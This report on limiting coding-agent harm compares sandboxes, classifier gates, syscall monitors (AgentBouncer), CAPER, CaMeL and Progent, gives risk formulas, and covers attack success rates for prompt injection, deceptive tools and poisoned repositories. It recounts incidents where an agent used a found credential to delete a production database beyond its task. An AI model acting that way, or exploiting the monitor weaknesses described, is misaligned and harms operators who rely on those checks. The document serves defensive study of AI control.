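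A gate can allow more actions inside a virtual machine, whose boundary it doesn't control. The agent can install system packages or leave an inner sandbox without reaching the host's files, unless somebody attached those files or the virtual machine itself fails. But Anthropic warns that any arrangement with network access can leak data that the agent can read, and that the agent can still damage a project folder attached as writable.

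In Action A, an install script tries to change the user's SSH configuration. With a gate alone, the outcome depends on whether the classifier allows the install command. In a strict sandbox the write fails. In a virtual machine the write may succeed, but it changes only the virtual machine's SSH configuration.

With a gate at the sandbox's edge, the limits that remain after an approval depend on what the agent requested. If it asked only to contact the package registry, the limit on writing remains and stops the script. If it asked to run the whole install command outside the sandbox, one approval removes the limits on both network access and writing.

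Actions B and C are different because their harm happens on a remote server. If the agent can reach the server with a credential that permits the deletion or the post, a mistaken approval does the same damage in all four arrangements, because a virtual machine, for example, doesn't protect a branch on GitHub.

### Making each approval release less

The size of *W* depends partly on how finely a product divides its permissions. Anthropic advises users to give a tool access to one more folder or domain where that is enough, because the command then stays in the sandbox. Excluding the tool from the sandbox permits far more. If an excluded tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file to choose what runs outside the sandbox.

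Domain lists can keep an agent from reaching some destinations. OpenAI's internal policy allows expected sites, blocks chosen ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators also restrict employees to sandboxed modes, so users cannot remove the sandbox by choosing Full Access. Auto-review, the gate, can still approve individual actions outside the sandbox.

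An agent's credential matters more than the local sandbox for preventing harm on remote servers. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic gives the agent a GitHub credential with limited rights. If that credential does not allow deleting branches, the server rejects the deletion even when the classifier mistakenly approves it, as in Action B.

An approval can also be limited in time. PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's research monitor, withdraws permissions when a subtask ends. In one task, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one source file into another. PORTICO grants access to the second file through a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that stage of the task, and cancels it once the relevant tests pass. The agent cannot restore the handle through its own text. A new grant requires a trusted event, such as human approval or the start of a new phase.

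Someone has to specify in advance which event ends each permission. For an open-ended request to a coding agent, that may be harder than deciding what to permit.

### Approving effects before they become permanent

The CAPER gate runs a command in a container before judging it, so an approval makes the command's effects permanent rather than allowing it to start. Because the container has no network access, a mistaken approval can damage the files in it but cannot send anything out. The guarantee for everything outside the container still applies, as long as the container's isolation works.

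Wu and colleagues argue that their design could also allow access to package registries, because whatever a registry returns lands in the container, where it can be removed if the model refuses to keep it. In Action A, the model would read a report of the script's attempt to change the SSH configuration before deciding whether to keep the installation. Refusing could not take back the download request or any data hidden in it.

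On the SABER benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 19.7% without a gate. Inside Claude Code, CAPER reduced harm from auto mode's 14.8% to 10.0%. But the agent safely completed only 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER, down from 57.4% without a gate, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. On the 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a project tool, the agent undid changes in 66. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with CAPER. The two ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that being able to undo an action helps little if the agent that caused the damage has to notice it.

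Undoing local changes also cannot bring back data that has left the machine. On SABER, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, 1.5 points more than for the agent without a gate. Wu and colleagues say this is because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it, but a difference this small could be chance.

A trial run shows only what the program did that time. A tool whose behaviour depends on the date or the environment may act differently later.

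### A model that rules on system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) places a model at the point where the kernel intercepts system calls. When a tool tries to open a file, start a program or manage a process, the kernel pauses the call until AgentBouncer allows or refuses it. Network requests go through a proxy that applies the same procedure.

A single task produces about 28,000 of these decisions, so AgentBouncer settles nearly all of them without a model:

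1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request.
2. It consults a fixed profile, which by default has 60 rules allowing routine operations, such as running system programs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved everything in the relevant folder.
4. If none of these applies, it asks the model.

The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested operation. It judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. It must be more certain that the operation is safe when the need is less obvious. The model made an average of 7.8 decisions per task. Joos and Pradel calculate that calling the model for every operation would have taken about 25 hours per task.

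In testing, the system faced 340 attacks while the agent worked on real programming problems. The attacks combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: a prompt injection, a deceptive tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned repository.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Programming tasks solved, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
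| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| Fixed profile only, no model | 0% | 8.24% |

With only the fixed profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent could hardly work. Adding the model made the agent useful again but let 36 attacks through. This is the trade-off described by *P* and *W*, measured on one system. The profile alone permits only *P*, and every operation the model can approve belongs to *W*.

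The drop to 8.24% overstates how much an ordinary sandbox would interfere with tasks, because the fixed profile did not let the agent write to the project, which Codex and Claude Code allow by default. A fairer test would have compared the model with a profile that let the agent write to the project folder and reach the usual package registry. With that profile alone, some attacks might have succeeded, but the agent would also have completed many more tasks.

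A gate that checks system calls doesn't need to predict what a command will do. In one test, a tool presented as a patch checker also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task. A comparison system, AgentSentinel, monitored events and killed the offending process afterwards. In 24 attacks, the full harm had already occurred before the process was killed.

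The model still has to judge an operation's purpose, which the operation alone doesn't always reveal. Most of the successful attacks involved steps that were not clearly malicious, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attacks that added a justification to the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the 7.06% rate of the others. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, so the 10.59% success rate is not an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

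AgentBouncer's profile can contain rules that refuse an operation before the model is consulted, so the model cannot override them. The default profile has no such rules, because Joos and Pradel did not want to tune it to the attacks in their test. An operator who added a rule against changing the SSH configuration would have an enforced limit on Action A, and the model could still decide less critical cases.

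### Policies enforced by code

Capability systems attach explicit permissions to data or tools, and ordinary code enforces them. The best-known example for language models is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. The other extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot call any tools.

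A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a document to an address mentioned in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes cannot add a new tool call, because the program already exists. The text could supply a false address, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, and the policy can forbid sending the document there.

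On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss for office-type tasks with a limited set of tools. Coding is less suited to a program written in advance. As Joos and Pradel point out, a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails, and it learns why the test failed only by reading output that may be untrusted.

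*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, without changing how the agent plans. A rule might permit payments only to recipients on a list. With handwritten rules, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from about 41% to about 2%. Such rules work well when the arguments fully describe a call's effect, as a recipient and an amount do for a payment. The text of a shell command doesn't fully describe its effect, so a rule about that text has the same problem as any gate that reads commands.

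Progent can also have a model write the rules from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. Code still enforces every rule exactly, but one mistaken rule can wrongly approve many actions. If the model writes the policy before the model or the agent reads any untrusted material, and nothing can loosen it afterwards, planted text cannot widen the agent's permissions. But if the model can loosen the policy during the task, those limits are once again waivable.

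### The case against strict isolation

Even if limits that cannot be waived give the strongest guarantee, both companies offer a gate that can release actions from the sandbox or replace it. Their reason is that users abandon protection that gets in their way.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". According to its documentation, a Linux user may have to install two packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, add a security profile before the sandbox will start. Some tools, such as Docker, may not work inside it. A user who puts the whole Claude Code process in the sandbox runtime also has to list every folder and domain the process needs, including those for signing in.

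Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent stops at the boundary often make long background sessions impossible and push users towards Full Access. If a gate lets a few reviewed actions run outside the sandbox, those users may keep the sandbox for everything else.

The snapshot roughly shows when this argument holds. With Auto-review, 7.13% of actions ran after an approval to cross the boundary. If users had a strict sandbox instead and more than 7.13% of them turned it off, more actions would run without the enforced limits than under Auto-review, and with no review, assuming everyone does the same amount of work. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many users switched to Full Access, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's users passed that threshold. The comparison also treats all actions as equally risky, but the 713 escalations may be riskier than average because the agent needed more access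 for them.

OpenAI's evidence is also about a sandbox that requires manual approval for actions outside its limits, which interrupts people constantly. A strict sandbox blocks those actions without prompting the user, so the agent may find another way or the task may fail. Users could find this more or less annoying than approval prompts, and neither company has published a comparison.

The argument is strongest for individual developers, who maintain their own settings and can switch them off in a moment. A company can assign someone to update the lists of folders and domains, and it can prevent employees from leaving the sandbox, as OpenAI does with Full Access. The remaining drawback is that employees must wait for an administrator to change the policy when it blocks their work.

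## How should the remaining risk be estimated?

No arrangement of gate and sandbox blocks every harmful action, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a given machine and kind of work. The part that comes from the gate's mistakes is a product of four quantities:

expected yearly harm from gate errors = *N* × *d* × *m* × *L*

*N* is the number of actions the gate checks in a year, *d* the fraction of them that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate, and *L* the average loss from a dangerous action that the gate allows.

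A better gate lowers *m*. A sandbox limits which harms an approved action can cause. If it prevents the most severe ones, *L* falls even though the gate makes as many mistakes as before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation can cut expected harm substantially by narrowing an agent's authority, even if the agent is just as likely to fail.

The product leaves out two sources of harm. Some dangerous actions never reach the gate, such as ordinary project edits in auto mode. The sandbox can also fail, because of a kernel flaw, a loose policy or a route that nobody checks. A fuller estimate adds a term for each:

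expected yearly harm = (*N* × *d* × *m* × *L*) + (*K* × *L*ₖ) + (*s* × *L*ₛ)

*K* is the expected number of dangerous actions that skip the gate, and *L*ₖ is the average loss from each. *s* is the chance that the sandbox fails and harm follows, and *L*ₛ is the average loss when that happens. *L*ₛ may be much larger than *L*, because a failed sandbox allows the outcomes it was meant to prevent.

Several of these inputs will be guesses. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which proposes a more detailed framework, warns that its scores are for comparing systems and do not estimate absolute losses. The formula here is also better for ranking two set-ups than for predicting next year's costs.

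### A year with ten dangerous attempts

Suppose, for illustration, that a team's gate checks 50,000 actions a year and one in 5,000 is dangerous. That makes 10 dangerous actions a year. If the gate misses each one independently with probability *m*, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − (1 − *m*)¹⁰.

| Miss rate | Expected misses per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.7 | 84% |
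| 7% | 0.7 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |

Anthropic published the top two rates, one for real overeager actions and the other for Apollo Research's synthetic attacks. Neither rate describes this team's own work.

At 10 dangerous attempts a year, the team needs a miss rate of about 0.1% to keep the yearly chance of a miss near 1%. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent dangerous cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would only put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 6%. The team would need 300 years to collect 3,000 cases from its own work, so the evidence has to come from synthetic cases or from data pooled across many users.

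The fraction of dangerous actions is often harder to estimate than the miss rate. A team can start by reviewing its log of blocked actions. Suppose a year of blocks includes 8 correct ones and roughly 200 false alarms (0.4% of 50,000 actions). If the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions, 8 correct blocks imply about 10 attempts and 2 misses. But if it misses 70%, as Ji and colleagues found for the actions that auto mode's classifier judged in their test, the same 8 blocks imply about 27 attempts and 19 misses. A small number of correct blocks can therefore mean that the agent rarely attempts dangerous actions or that the gate misses most of them.

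Public incident reports don't provide the fraction either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. These reports show what can go wrong, but nobody knows how many sessions had no failure, and users are probably more likely to report severe failures than minor ones.

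A range is therefore better than a single estimate. If the fraction of actions that are dangerous could be ten times higher or lower than one in 5,000, a 17% miss rate gives 0.17 to 17 misses a year.

### Misses that come together

The 84% in the table assumes that the gate's ten verdicts are independent. If all ten attempts were instead the same command, run by the same script, and the gate always gave it the same verdict, the chance of any miss would be only 17%, but in a bad year the gate would miss all ten. The expected number of misses is 1.7 a year in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer years.

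The same holds across a company's machines. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a fleet of coding agents that share one model. A bad update degrades every agent's judgment at once, so adding more agents doesn't average out the risk. Its proposed remedy is to remove the destructive permission from the agents or restrict which of them hold it.

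Retries raise the estimate because they give the agent more chances. In an interactive session, Claude Code pauses after three denials in a row, so an agent may get three attempts at the same forbidden result. If the gate has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% (1 − 0.83³), and ten such cases a year would produce an average of 4.3 successes instead of 1.7. This estimate is pessimistic, because a blocked agent often switches to something safe and a gate tends to block near-copies of commands it has already blocked.

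### What a second gate adds

Adding a second gate can greatly lower the miss rate, but only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. If two gates each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, 1% of those actions get past both. If both gates miss the same actions, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second gate adds nothing. In general, for miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint miss rate lies between max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) and the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂.

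Where it falls within those bounds depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two gates' errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that judge the same input:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When two gates each have a 10% miss rate, their joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × *ρ*. A correlation of *ρ* = 0.43 makes it about 4.9%, nearly five times the rate for independent gates.

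*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that correlation as the median between pairs of model judges when requests for human review count as misses. Yang tested four language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The table shows two of the pairs, but counts requests for review as catches.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
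|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent gates by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the gates' typical miss rate. The two language models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent gates (ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105), and the rules and the model together are equivalent to about two.

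Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the models, which is encouraging, but the planned statistical tests could not establish independence. Even an independent layer can be inaccurate. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from cloud and deployment work, which they did not target.

A layer's own accuracy doesn't show how much it adds to the other layers. Yang added a pack of cloud-service rules that cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. A team choosing a second gate should therefore measure how many of the first gate's misses each candidate catches.

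Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

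Those percentages are not joint miss rates. A gate can only allow or block, so two gates that both misjudge a dangerous action must give the same wrong answer. The remaining risk depends on how often they misjudge the same action, which Yang's experiment measures more directly. There too, pairs of models from different vendors showed no clear advantage once Yang considered only the pairs with reliable records of which model had answered. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews similar evidence from software written by several models and advises measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

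Anthropic says that auto mode's scan for planted instructions and its classifier "compound". The classifier doesn't read the text that the scan examines, so the two probably share fewer misses than two models judging the same command would. But Anthropic gives no joint miss rate, so a risk estimate shouldn't simply multiply their separate miss rates.

### Why the average loss misleads

A missed command may delete a scratch file or a company's only copy of its customer data. In data on cyber losses, a few very large events pull the average far above the typical case. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,667 incidents with a known loss. For unintentional disclosures of data, the median loss was $0.1 million and the mean was $1.34 million. For malicious breaches, the median was $0.5 million and the mean was $22.13 million.

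The dollar amounts don't apply to coding agents. The incidents came from a database that mostly covers American organisations, and only 3.5% of its events had a known loss. But a coding agent with wide access can also cause losses that vary widely in size, so its average loss may depend just as heavily on rare events.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the chance of an incident exposing at least *V* people's identities falls in proportion to 1/*V*⁰·⁷. Incidents exposing 2*V* to 4*V* identities are therefore about 0.62 times as frequent as those exposing *V* to 2*V*, but twice as large, so they contribute about 1.23 times as much to the average incident size. If the pattern continued without limit, that average would be infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) also reports exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses.

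Real losses have a ceiling, and the average loss depends largely on how high it is. For example, with an exponent of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1,000, lowering the ceiling from $1 billion to $1 million cuts the average loss from about $208,000 to $24,000, almost ninefold. This reduces expected harm more than improving a gate's miss rate from 17% to 7%, which cuts it only 2.4-fold.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare losses. Suppose that, of every 1,000 dangerous actions the team's gate misses, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. The average loss is about $11,000 per miss, so at 1.7 misses a year the expected loss is about $18,700 a year. In almost every year the team would lose a few thousand dollars at most, and the $10 million loss would occur about once in 590 years. A vendor with 10,000 such customers should expect about 17 of these $10 million losses every year.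 A company that could not survive a $10 million loss should consider its probability separately, because an expected loss of $18,700 a year looks affordable.

Severity scores cannot stand in for *L*. The top score on Al Hasan and Biswas's five-point scale covers both the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and an unnecessary $2,400 cloud bill. Anthropic reserves the top of its 0-to-10 scale for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. These scores only rank incidents, and a 10 may cause thousands of times as much loss as a 7.

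### Accidents and attacks

Multiplying frequencies estimates the risk from accidents reasonably well, because an agent that is overeager or makes an honest mistake isn't looking for the gate's weak points. An adaptive attacker is looking for them, so for attacks it is more useful to estimate how much effort it takes to find a bypass and how much would be lost if somebody found one.

Suppose finding a bypass costs $20,000 and yields $200 from each machine. An attacker who can reach more than 100 machines makes a profit. Many users run the same gate with the same default rules, so one bypass may work on all their machines. A user can do little to raise the cost of finding a bypass but can reduce what it yields, for example by keeping valuable credentials off the machine. Profit is only a rough guide, because some attackers want to do damage and don't need to earn anything.

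Testers who measure how difficult a bypass is should attack the complete setup. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied safeguards against jailbreaks, explain that results from testing each layer separately do not predict what an adaptive attacker achieves against all the layers together.

The probability of an attack is usually unknown, but a company can still work out what the agent could reach if the gate approved everything the attacker wanted. If the resulting loss would be intolerable, the company needs a limit that the gate cannot override.

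### From worst outcomes to a decision

The following procedure combines the two kinds of estimate:

1. List the worst outcomes, such as "the production database is gone". Listing dangerous commands instead would miss other commands with the same effect.
2. Mark the outcomes that a sandbox, a missing credential or a server's own rules make unreachable, and write down the conditions. A limit that the gate can waive doesn't count.
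3. Estimate the rest. For accidents, use the formula with low and high values. For attacks, assume that the gate fails.
4. For each outcome that is still too likely or too costly, remove the agent's access, require a human decision or keep a backup.

A backup helps recover from deletion or damage, but it can't undo a leak, a payment or a sent message. These need a human decision beforehand or no access at all.

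Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Adding a reviewer like that would reduce the team's misses from 1.7 a year to 1.6. A request for review should count as a catch only if somebody will examine it. For one of Yang's models, the miss rate was 1.4% when such requests counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses.

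Suppose a developer runs auto mode and a strict sandbox on a laptop that holds a token for the production database. The sandbox allows the cloud provider's domain.

| Worst outcome | Reachable? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Production database deleted | Yes, with the token | Token without deletion rights; separate backup |
| Customer data published | Yes, if the agent can read the data and a permitted site accepts it | Block access to the data; human decision before publishing |
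| SSH configuration changed | No, if the sandbox's conditions hold | Test that the write fails |
| Unsaved project work lost | Yes | Frequent copies outside the project folder |

PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, suffered the first of these outcomes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company's agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. According to the hosting provider, Railway, whose version appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway treated the request as valid, as it would have for a developer's own script.

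Techzine reported that the backups on the same volume disappeared with the data. Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. A local sandbox would have prevented the deletion only if it had kept the agent from reading the token or reaching Railway.

Suppose one in ten of the team's missed actions destroys the production database, and each loss costs $200,000 without a usable backup and $5,000 with one. At a 17% miss rate, the expected number of such losses is 0.17 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 16%.

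| Set-up | Expected yearly harm from this outcome |
|---|---|
| 17% miss rate, no usable backup | $34,000 |
| 7% miss rate, no usable backup | $14,000 |
| 17% miss rate, usable backup | $850 |
| 7% miss rate, usable backup | $350 |

The backup reduces the loss far more than the better gate does, but only if it covers the event and the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a database with 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped him restore the data within about a day. He then planned regular restore tests and protection against deletion, and decided to review every plan and run destructive actions himself.

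In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume.

Moving the production token off the laptop would be even more effective. The agent could not delete the database unless it found another credential that works. The developer could use a separate session, without an agent, for the few commands that need the token.

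Suppose the same team moves the agent to a disposable virtual machine that has no credentials, contains only a copy of the project, and can reach only a package registry. The gate still misses 1.7 dangerous actions a year, but if rebuilding the machine after each one costs $20, the expected harm is $34 a year. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance that the isolation fails and causes a $200,000 loss would add $200 a year. Lowering the gate's miss rate from 17% to 7% would save $20 a year, so the team should work on the isolation instead, for example by checking that the machine has no shared folders and no unintended route to the internet.

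These figures leave out leaks of confidential code through requests to the registry, and harmful changes that take effect only when someone runs the project elsewhere. Discarding the virtual machine doesn't remove changes the team has already copied out of it, so a person should review the agent's work before it reaches a machine that holds credentials.
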